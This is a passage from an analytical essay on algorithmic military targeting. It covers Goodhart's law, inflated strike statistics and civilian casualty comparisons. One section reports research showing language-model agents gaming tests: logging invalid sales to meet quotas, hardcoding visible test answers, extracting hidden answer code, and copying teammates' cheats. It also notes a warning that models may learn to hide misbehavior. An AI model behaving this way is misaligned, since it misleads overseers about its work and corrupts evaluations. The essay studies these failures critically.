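Review can work better than this. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied the air operations center that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British officers led some shifts and Americans led others. According to *Kill Chain*, Fyfe found that the Americans pressed ahead while the British methodically reconsidered the risks and benefits before approving a strike. The British-led shifts were slower, but had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Fyfe described the British influence as "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace, and recorded numerous occasions when the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too fast.

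The British officers' more restrictive rules of engagement may explain some of the better record that Fyfe attributes to their temperament. They may also have handled fewer strikes or easier ones. Because serious errors are rare, the difference could also be luck. If the British led a third of the shifts and were no more careful than other officers, there would still be about a 30 percent chance that three serious errors all fell on other shifts.

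Still, Fyfe describes a plausible mechanism, in which officers use the extra time to reconsider and sometimes hold back. In Uruzgan the ground commander also waited, for several hours, but the drone crew and the command posts did not use the delay to test their assumptions, and McHale's report concluded that the time was "wasted."

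## What happens when the enemy adapts and the criterion grades its own results?

Even a careful reviewer relies on the enemy behaving as the criterion's designers expected, and on records that show which earlier strikes were mistakes. The US Air Force could rely on neither in its campaign against trucks in Laos during the Vietnam War.

### Listening for trucks

In late 1967 the Air Force began operating Igloo White, a system for detecting traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the web of jungle roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the South. It used about 20,000 sensors, most of which picked up sound or vibration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Aircraft relayed the signals to a base in Thailand, where analysts used two IBM computers to work out a convoy's speed and direction so that bombers could meet it.

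The system used noises and tremors as proxies for trucks. Wind, thunder and frogs could also set off the sensors, but analysts could hope to filter out those signals because their sources weren't trying to deceive anyone. The North Vietnamese adapted by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in trees to foil the sensors, some of which detected people chemically. Nalty (2005) adds in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, that they could destroy a sensor, avoid it or deceive it, perhaps just by playing a recording of truck noise. Neither account measures how often these tricks worked.

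Avoiding the sensors may have mattered more than fooling them. Aircraft could plant sensors only along roads the Americans knew about, and the North Vietnamese were building one or two miles of new road a day. They also floated supplies down rivers. According to a wartime Air Force study by Project CHECO (2020), since posted online, the American command in Vietnam reported in February 1971 that sensors on one road into Cambodia had detected only 11 vehicles, probably because the cargo was going by water. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail without the system detecting them.

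### Who escapes a known criterion

Fighters have responded to phone tracking in similar ways. The anonymous former operator who described how drones located phones also said that Taliban fighters mixed up their SIM cards in a bag at meetings so everyone left with a different one. Crude evasion can attract attention, since SKYNET's analysts looked for people who often changed SIM cards or switched off their phones. A more careful fighter could leave his phone at home, switched on, with a relative who uses it normally.

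He could also travel with civilians. An official said the Americans would have held their fire in Yemen in 2002 if women had been present. A fighter who learns of such a rule has a reason to take women along, which puts them in danger if the rule changes or the crew doesn't see them.

Adaptation perversely leaves the wrong people exposed. The invented criterion from earlier flags 18 of 20 fighters and 49 of 980 other people, for a precision of 27 percent. If 14 of the 18 fighters learn the rule and change their habits, the list contains four fighters and the same 49 others, and precision drops to about 8 percent. The 49 stay on the list because a farmer who doesn't know that loading a van at night looks suspicious has no reason to stop. The four remaining fighters are probably the newest or most careless.

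Keeping the criterion secret slows the enemy's adaptation, but it also prevents civilians from protecting themselves. An armed group can study which of its members were killed, work out the rule and order everyone to change their behavior, but civilians such as farmers have no organization to do this for them.

Evasion also hampers the enemy. A commander who gives up his phone has to send orders more slowly, and the North Vietnamese put a great deal of labor into roads that avoided the bombing. A force can therefore benefit from a criterion even when its enemies know it. But the force may not notice that the criterion no longer identifies them, because the list of targets stays long. In the example, it shrinks only from 67 names to 53.

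### When a truck counted as destroyed

While the North Vietnamese were adapting, the Air Force's reported results kept improving. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. AC-130 gunship crews made well over half of the 1970–71 claims and mostly found trucks with their own sensors, though critics often attribute the Air Force's claims to Igloo White.

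According to *Kill Chain*, the CIA reported that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The figures in the CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) give weaker support to this claim. For 1971, the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000 damaged, while the CIA estimated that North Vietnam had 18,000 to 23,000. The Air Force's total exceeds that estimate only if damaged trucks are included, and a damaged truck could be repaired and hit again. Senate staff made the stronger statement in April 1971, when they said that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of the North's trucks.

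Between 1965 and 1971, the Air Force reported destroying about 54,300 trucks. The CIA estimated that North Vietnam imported 36,400 in those years and that its fleet grew by at least 6,000. If these estimates are right, North Vietnam can't have lost more than about 30,000 trucks from all causes combined. The CIA acknowledged that its import figures might be too low.

Much of the exaggeration came from the definition of a destroyed truck. In the 1970–71 season, AC-130 crews counted a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimeter shell hit it, even if it did not burn or explode. No higher headquarters had ordered this rule. Near the end of the season, the Air Force tested it by firing at American trucks at Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam. Some direct hits did only minor damage. Near misses, which crews had been reporting as damage, did little more than flatten tires.

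The Air Force then counted a truck as destroyed only if it burned or exploded. It estimated that under this rule the gunships would have claimed 4,595 destroyed trucks instead of 10,112, but it did not reduce the season's official total. The new rule still used a proxy, since a fire might destroy the cargo but leave a truck that mechanics could repair or strip for parts.

Earlier evidence had also suggested that the claims were too high. In the 1969–70 season, a reconnaissance wing was asked to photograph the sites of 4,747 claimed truck kills. It got good pictures of most of the sites but could confirm only 171 kills. Airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" was consuming the wreckage. Some of the coordinates were wrong, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees, but the wing's commander still thought it should have confirmed many more.

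Some historians are less critical of the Air Force's claims. Eduard Mark found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. Mark said this did not prove the claims, but thought it made them a reasonable basis for discussion. Nalty points out that North Vietnam may have ordered the extra trucks in 1971 for its coming offensive, not to replace losses.

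*Kill Chain* goes too far in saying that the system's output was the only measure of its performance and that no outsider had standing to challenge it. Air Force headquarters in the Pacific questioned the claimed truck kills in May 1970, and the Senate staff and the CIA did so later. Crews claimed to have destroyed 16,226 trucks in 1970–71, but the sensor data, even with an allowance for undetected traffic, indicated that no more than about 6,000 had entered Laos and not returned. The Air Force kept its own counting method despite these challenges and the sensor data.

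Project CHECO shows that the claims also distorted the estimate of how many supplies were getting through. Analysts started with the trucks that sensors detected near the exits from Laos, then subtracted those that crews reported destroyed between there and the border. Each false kill on that stretch removed a truckload from the estimate, even though the truck might have delivered it. The sensors also missed traffic on rivers and hidden roads, which lowered the estimate further and made the American effort to stop supplies look more successful than it was.

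By this method, the Air Force estimated that about 12 percent of the supplies entering Laos in 1970–71 got through. General William Momyer, who had commanded the air force responsible for the campaign, later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had analyzed the war for the Pentagon, thought more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield, though his figure covered more than this one season.

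### When a dead man counted as an enemy

American commanders in Vietnam counted bodies because they had few other ways to measure progress in a war without front lines. Officers whose units reported more enemy dead looked more successful, so they had a reason to count any dead Vietnamese as Viet Cong. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the Army's 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. That ratio of nearly 15 bodies for each weapon suggests that many of the dead were not fighters, even though some guerrillas were unarmed and others' rifles were carried off by their comrades.

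The counting method described in *Secret 'Kill List' Tests Obama's Principles* (Becker and Shane, The New York Times, May 2012) raised the same problem. The article, which drew on interviews with three dozen of Obama's current and former advisers, reported that the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people found near terrorist activity or with a top al-Qaeda operative were "probably up to no good."

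In Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes*, Heller compares this passage to a remark by William Calley, the lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre: "If those people weren't all VC then prove it to me." Both put the burden of proof on the victims. But a reader of the post pointed out that the legal review before a strike is separate from the damage assessment afterward. A force that labels the dead carelessly may therefore still have chosen its targets with care.

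Officials disputed parts of the report but never published the rule. In ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, an anonymous official said the account was "not wrong" but described a narrower case. The official said that if men of fighting age were in a house where the government knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all of them were involved. The White House declined to comment on the record. Its press secretary, Jay Carney, said Obama took extraordinary measures to avoid civilian casualties, but this did not explain how the government counted them.

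Senator Saxby Chambliss, the top Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said he knew of no change in how the government counted the dead. His statement is consistent with the report if, as Airwars says, the method was understood to date from the Bush administration.

The White House issued a clearer denial in a May 2013 fact sheet, which said that military-age males could be non-combatants and that officials did not count all such males near a target as combatants. This contradicts the broadest reading of the 2012 report, but officials could still have presumed that most of these men were combatants until someone proved otherwise. The fact sheet also does not say how officials had counted them in earlier years.

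The category "military-age male" was vague. Zenko notes that military doctrine does not define it, and that American and Afghan forces in parts of Afghanistan could require biometric scans of all males between 15 and 70.

Officials used the numbers this method produced to defend the strikes. In June 2011 John Brennan said there had not been "a single collateral death" in nearly a year, and a senior official put all civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama in single digits, far below independent counts. Other officials complained to the White House. One called the method "guilt by association" and said it produced "deceptive" estimates, according to The Intercept (2014).

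The Drone Papers describe a similar practice in the military's own strikes. The slides use the label EKIA, for "enemy killed in action," for people who died in strikes aimed at someone else. The anonymous source of the slides said that unidentified men kept this label unless evidence emerged after their deaths that they were not enemy fighters. The slides show that the military used the label, but the only evidence for the rule about removing it is the source's account.

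### A test that every criterion passes

A counting rule of this kind makes almost any criterion look accurate. Suppose a force kills 1,000 men under each of three criteria: a strong one, a weak one, and one that picks men at random from a population in which 6 percent are fighters. The force records every dead man as a fighter unless later intelligence shows he was a civilian, which happens for 5 percent of the civilians killed.

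| Criterion | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilians later cleared | True precision | Recorded precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 900 | 100 | 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| Weak | 400 | 600 | 30 | 40% | 97% |
| Random | 60 | 940 | 47 | 6% | 95.3% |

The strong criterion is 15 times as precise as random choice, but the two differ by only about four percentage points in the records. If *p* is the true precision and *q* is the share of dead civilians whom the force later clears, then

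recorded precision = 1 − *q* × (1 − *p*).

The record is correct if investigators clear every civilian, but it shows 100 percent accuracy for any criterion if they clear none. The force also controls *q*, the share of civilians whom investigators clear, so it can make its record look better by investigating less. In remote parts of Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States had few informants, *q* may have been low even when officials wanted to know the truth.

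These labels could do more damage if the force used them to train software. Suppose a program learns from a list of 1,000 supposed fighters, of whom 900 are fighters. The force then adds the 970 men it killed under the weak criterion and never cleared, of whom 400 were fighters. Only 1,300 of the 1,970 names are now correct, so the list's accuracy has fallen from 90 percent to 66 percent.

The new names also share whatever trait made the force attack them. If the weak criterion was traveling by truck at night, all 970 did that. If 10 percent of the people on the original list did too, then 54 percent of those on the expanded list did. A program retrained on that list will treat night travel as much stronger evidence than before and flag more night travelers. When the force kills them and records them as fighters, the records will seem to confirm that the program was right.

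No public evidence shows that a military has trained a targeting program on the labels assigned to people it killed. The nearest documented case is SKYNET, whose researchers chose extra training examples partly for their travel patterns. The training data therefore reflected the researchers' expectations, but the labels came from intelligence reports, not strikes.

Such feedback is only an inference in Lavender's case. Col. Yoav's unit often updated its earlier system during the 2021 operation, so new labels could have entered it quickly. But none of Abraham's sources says where the new data came from, or how the army recorded a man it had killed but never identified.

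## How do these failures fit Goodhart's law and specification gaming?

When fighters swap SIM cards to evade phone tracking, phone records become a worse guide to who is a fighter. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Keith Hoskin later reworded Goodhart's law and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

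AI researchers use Goodhart's law and the related idea of specification gaming to explain why programs do things their designers did not want. Both ideas fit some of the targeting cases well and others badly.

### Why high scores are partly luck

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail. They imagine a "regulator" who can't observe the goal directly, and so accepts every case where some measure exceeds a cut-off. An officer who accepts every name above a threshold is in the same position.

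The first type, regressional Goodhart, affects every imperfect measure. Anyone who picks high scorers picks some people who really have the quality sought and others whose scores are too high by chance. The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *V* be how much a man really does for an armed group, compared with the population average, and let his score *U* be *V* plus noise. Suppose that *V* and the noise are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and variances *s*² and *e*². For a man who scores *u*, the likelihood of a true value *v* is proportional to

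exp(−*v*² / 2*s*²) × exp(−(*u* − *v*)² / 2*e*²).

The first factor reflects how common that true value is, and the second how easily noise could turn it into a score of *u*. The product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak, where *v* / *s*² = (*u* − *v*) / *e*². Solving for *v* gives the average true value among men who score *u*:

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

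If true values have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5, true values account for 100/125, or 80 percent, of the variance in scores. Men who score 40 points above average then have true values 32 points above it on average, and the other 8 points are noise. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 10, an average of 20 of their 40 points are noise.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this apparently the easiest type to beat, since anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it. The correction shrinks every score by the same fraction, so it changes how much confidence to place in a score but not the ranking. An officer looking for the people most likely to be fighters should still start with the highest scores.

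That advice depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are common enough to dominate the top scores. Among those scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

Mistaken identity could have this effect. In the invented territory of 500,000 men, the 30,000 fighters' scores average 3 and everyone else's average 0. Suppose one in 1,000 of the non-fighters uses a phone that once belonged to a senior commander, and the software gives these 470 men scores above 6. Fighters make up 93 percent of the men who score above 3 but only 8 percent of those who score above 6, because 40 fighters score that high. Raising the cut-off usually makes a list more reliable, but raising it from 3 to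 6 here would remove nearly all the fighters and keep all the men with a commander's old phone.

### Extreme cases and changed conditions

In extremal Goodhart, the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Garrabrant's earlier post on the four types, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, notes that the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.

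The Al Jazeera reporter whom SKYNET ranked so highly may be a similar case. For most people, traveling a little more like a courier may be weak evidence of being one, but someone who fits the pattern almost perfectly may have another job that requires the same travel. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a closer match, an "ignored additional cause," in which something other than the goal raises the score, as journalism did here.

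Applying a model trained in peacetime to displaced families also resembles extremal Goodhart, because moving house no longer indicates what it did when the model was trained, but the cause is different. In extremal Goodhart, selecting high scorers takes the regulator into unfamiliar conditions. In Gaza, conditions changed for everyone, whatever their scores, partly because of the army's evacuation order.

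Causal Goodhart, in which the regulator's own action changes the relationship between proxy and goal, is therefore a better match. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. An army that treats a change of address as suspicious and then orders a million people to move has similarly made its own data less reliable. This applies to Lavender only if the system used changes of address in 2023 and the army had not corrected for the displacement, and neither is publicly known.

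Striking people because they share a chat group with a militant also sounds like a causal failure, since joining a group doesn't make anyone a fighter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term this way for a program that learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and then selects answers that are longer but no better. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, reserve "causal" for cases where the regulator intervenes, and classify mere selection on a correlate as regressional or extremal. By their definition, an army would make the causal mistake if it shut down chat groups and expected the number of militants to fall.

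### Enemies and subordinates

The fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, involves other people with their own goals. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. Playing recorded truck noise next to a sensor is a similar deception. Garrabrant considers this type the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories include the cobra effect, in which people respond to a reward. In the story behind the name, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred snakes to collect the money. The gunship crews who counted a truck as destroyed whenever a shell hit it come close to the cobra effect, although they may have believed their own counts. Manheim and Garrabrant class the failure as causal if the authority that needs the information alters the figures itself, as when a teacher changes grades without anyone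 learning more. Presuming that dead men were combatants fits that description.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The targeting cases support this objection, because a commander can change what gunship crews gain from a high count but has no such control over an enemy hiding from sensors.

### Satisfying the letter of an instruction

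Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving what its author wanted. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples from AI research (*Specification gaming*, 2020). Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn a numerical reward. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting blocks along the course, so it circled the same few blocks instead of finishing the race.

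Krakovna and colleagues blame the instructions for these results, since the learning method worked as intended. A better program can do more damage under slightly wrong instructions because it finds loopholes that a worse one misses. Having people judge the results doesn't always help. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The human evaluator saw only the camera's view, much as a reviewing officer may see only the file that a targeting program produced.

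In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) tried to map these problems onto Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart effect.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies mistakes in the instructions instead. A misweighted reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A cut-off that treats sparing a fighter as several times worse than killing a civilian would be misweighted if its author did not intend that. In an ontological error, the reward measures a different concept from the intended one, such as average traffic speed instead of commuting time. The army's check of Lavender's names made this kind of error if it tested for affiliation with Hamas when the army wanted members of the military wing.

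The third kind is an error of scope, where the measure covers only part of what matters. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on highways may push traffic onto local streets. The American sensors in Laos, which missed rivers and hidden roads, had the same weakness.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin treatment, then trained programs of different sizes on them. Programs did badly by the true objective with five of the nine: one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of flaw, but they show that a flawed reward doesn't always cause harm.

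In four of the five cases, the damage appeared suddenly as programs became larger. When the reward was average speed, smaller programs let cars merge onto a highway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp so that everyone else could drive faster. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a military that finds a strong correlation between its criterion and known fighters shouldn't assume that the criterion is safe to optimize heavily.

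### When can a proxy mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let *J*₁ be the true value of a policy and *J*₂ its value according to the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy can rank two policies in the opposite order from the true goal. Suppose a commander wants to kill fighters and thinks each civilian death cancels out one dead fighter. A cautious policy kills 90 fighters and 10 civilians, for a true value of 80. A looser policy kills 100 fighters and 50 civilians, for a true value of 50. If headquarters counts all the dead, the looser policy scores higher, 150 to 100.

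Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may include any random mixture of actions, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or one of the two is constant. A proxy can therefore rank the individual actions correctly and still be hackable. Suppose the true values of bombing roads A, B and C are 0, 2 and 3, while the proxy values are 0, 1 and 3. Both measures rank the roads in the same order. Flipping a coin between A and C has an average value of 1.5 on either measure, so switching from B to the coin flip raises the proxy value from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.5.

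This theorem shows that nearly every proxy could mislead someone, but not how often one will. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true goal than some baseline policy. For Lavender, a natural baseline would be officers choosing targets by hand. When the IDF says its tools have reduced collateral damage, it is claiming to have beaten that baseline, but outsiders don't have the figures to check this.

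### Learning the wrong goal from the right instructions

A program can also go wrong when its instructions are correct. In goal misgeneralization, a program performs well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). One agent earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and trained alongside an expert it could follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing points. In training, the goals of following the partner and visiting the spheres in order had led to the same behavior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar agent, which earned rewards for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level.

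A program that scores people could fail in the same way. "Find militants" and "find people who often change phones and addresses" might pick out many of the same people in peacetime records, but they would not in wartime. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system, even one without desires, so a classifier can qualify, but a program that merely breaks down in new conditions does not. In one of their simulations, an agent kept collecting shields after the monsters it needed them for were gone, because its training episodes had lasted only 25 steps. The problem disappeared when training episodes lasted 100 steps.

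The definition also requires correct feedback during training, which Lavender did not have if its list of militants really included civil defense workers. A program could have both problems, learning from a bad list and then also misjudging people in wartime.

### What current AI models do

Most of these examples involve small programs in simple simulations, but recent language models also game their instructions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that leading models earn high visible rewards while neglecting hidden safety goals, even when they haven't been trained on the task.

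The task in one experiment closely resembles working under a target quota. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to record sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales fell short of the quota, but a model could still reach it by logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. This was one of eight tests, and every leading model they tried, mostly from 2025, gamed most of the eight at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tests 32 to 170 percent more often. Telling models not to exploit a loophole substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

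*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents by having them write 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that used several features together. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger programs often did worse by the true objective. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary failure to make the features work together.

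Gaming can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, measured the length of tasks by how long they take people, and tried to estimate the length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed half the time. The model cheated in several ways, including extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. The Air Force's count of destroyed trucks similarly depended on how "destroyed" was defined.

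Models can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

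OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models may be far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report described in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The security company Gray Swan has published a tracker that compares models on reward hacking, according to *Reward-Hacking* (2026). METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehavior could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

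There is no public evidence that a targeting program has cheated like this. But an army that told a language-model agent to deliver 100 vetted targets by morning would be giving it a task much like the sales test.

### Where the comparison works

Goodhart's original law is about criteria that become misleading because somebody uses them. As one test of the comparison, the table shows whether this happened in the main cases, taking the disputed accounts of Lavender as reported.

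| Case | Closest type | Did using the criterion make it misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers on a noisy measure | Regressional | Partly; selection favors lucky scores, but the measure is no worse than before |
| A reporter who scored like a courier | Extremal, or an ignored additional cause | No |
| Members of a militant's chat group | Regressional, or causal in the looser sense | No |
| Families who moved on the army's orders | Causal, if the army did not correct for it | No, but the army's own order did |
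| Decoy noises and swapped SIM cards | Adversarial | Yes |
| Sensors only on known roads | Error of scope, then adversarial | Yes, because traffic moved elsewhere |
| Exaggerated truck claims | Cobra effect, specification gaming | Probably, if crews wanted high totals |
| Quotas that lower the cut-off | Specification gaming by people | Yes; the count stops tracking useful targets |
| Civil defense workers on a training list | Ontological error | No; the list was wrong from the start |
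| A school with a military label | None | No |

Lavender is an imperfect fit for the machine-learning examples. By Abraham's account, it is a classifier, which scores people but does not take actions to earn a reward. It is trained to match a list of names, and it cannot improve its results by misleading an officer the way the robot hand misled its evaluator.

The army does the optimizing when it demands more targets and adjusts the cut-off to get them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) similarly attributes part of the harm from metrics to the business practices around them. An intelligence unit ordered to deliver 100 names a day can comply by accepting weaker evidence, just as a model can meet a sales quota with invalid sales. But this is gaming only if the commanders wanted 100 well-supported targets. If they knowingly accepted weaker evidence to get a longer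 list, the unit did what they intended.

Goodhart's law is often read as a warning against pushing a measure too far. With Lavender, officers reportedly pushed the number of targets too far, rather than the scores. They lowered the score cut-off, which made selection less strict.

Wrong training labels are another kind of problem, because they teach the program to look for the wrong thing before anyone uses its scores. The term "ontological error" describes this better than any of the four Goodhart types.

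The school at Minab hardly fits Goodhart's law or specification gaming. Its label was wrong because nobody had updated it, not because anyone had gamed it, and it would have been just as wrong if no one had ever used it to plan a strike.

These distinctions matter because the types of failure need different remedies. Raising a cut-off can reduce errors from ordinary noise, but it won't exclude a decoy that sounds exactly like a truck. Keeping a criterion secret may make an enemy slower to adapt, but it can't correct an old database entry. Retraining a program on recent records could reduce its errors about displaced families, unless those records count every dead man as a fighter.

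## Do strikes chosen this way kill more civilians?

Defenders of data-driven targeting can accept that its criteria sometimes fail and still argue that older methods killed more civilians. Testing this argument requires both civilian deaths per strike and total civilian deaths, because a tool can lower one while raising the other. If it halves deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes, total deaths rise by 50 percent.

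### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military brought Maven's software to Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Maven then marked people and vehicles in drone video but did not score anyone as a likely fighter, so the case tests faster detection, not a criterion like Lavender's.

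The Intercept's version of Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after Maven's arrival. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
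| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, but most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate accounts for 19.

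The higher rate could be due to chance. About nine strikes in the first period and 31 or more in the second reportedly harmed civilians. If strikes were equally likely to harm civilians in both periods, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

Earlier in 2017, Trump had also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty there. His administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without new software. Some strikes in the "before" period already took place under the looser rules, which also makes the comparison less reliable.

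Strikes carried out after Maven was introduced did not necessarily use it. The special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. They later found that it sometimes helped, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Nobody has published how many of the 153 strikes it contributed to.

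The death counts also have weaknesses. Airwars collects local reports and gives each incident a low and a high estimate. It grades a case "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and US forces probably acted nearby. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a low estimate of 91 deaths for all fair or confirmed cases. The two low estimates in the comparison total 104, so they probably include weaker reports, unless Airwars has added cases since. Local sources may also describe dead fighters as civilians.

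Official figures are no better. In February 2020, US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed seven attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The woman and child died in the same strike, and the command denied their deaths for a year before admitting them, according to Airwars (2018).

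Later years suggest that policy determines the number of strikes more than software does. After Trump loosened the rules again in 2025, the United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined (DeCamp, 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*). It therefore carried out fewer than 124 in Biden's four years, although Maven was spreading through the military then. In 2026, it had carried out at least 104 by the end of November. Outsiders will find it harder to judge these strikes because Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

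### Raids and airstrikes in Operation Haymaker

In Operation Haymaker, American special operations forces hunted members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in northeastern Afghanistan. They pursued a particular person in each mission, using informants, intercepted signals and drone video to locate them. Leaked slides in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, part of the Drone Papers, compare raids and airstrikes over five months of 2012.

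| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets captured or killed | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slides | 48% | 70% |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |

Only 19 of the 155 people killed in one set of airstrikes, or about one in eight, were intended targets. Over 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people, including at least 35 intended targets. The slides don't show how many of the others were civilians, such as neighbors, and how many were fighters traveling with the target, because the military labeled them all as enemies by default. The anonymous source of the slides thought most were men or teenage boys in groups that the military attacked because the target might be among them.

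Haymaker is more informative about the method of attack. The raids and airstrikes belonged to the same campaign and pursued people chosen in the same way, yet the raids killed 2 people and the airstrikes killed 155. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since only soldiers on the ground can take prisoners, and commanders may have sent aircraft where a raid was too dangerous. But the slides' success rate doesn't reflect the gap, because it is the number of intended targets divided by the number of missions. An airstrike that kills only the target counts the same as one that also kills nine other people.

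Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, studied airstrikes in Afghanistan for the military and found that drone strikes were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft. He blamed the camera's narrow view and the fact that the teams involved were spread across the world. Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different kinds of missions, which could explain some of the difference.

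### Who the drones killed in Pakistan

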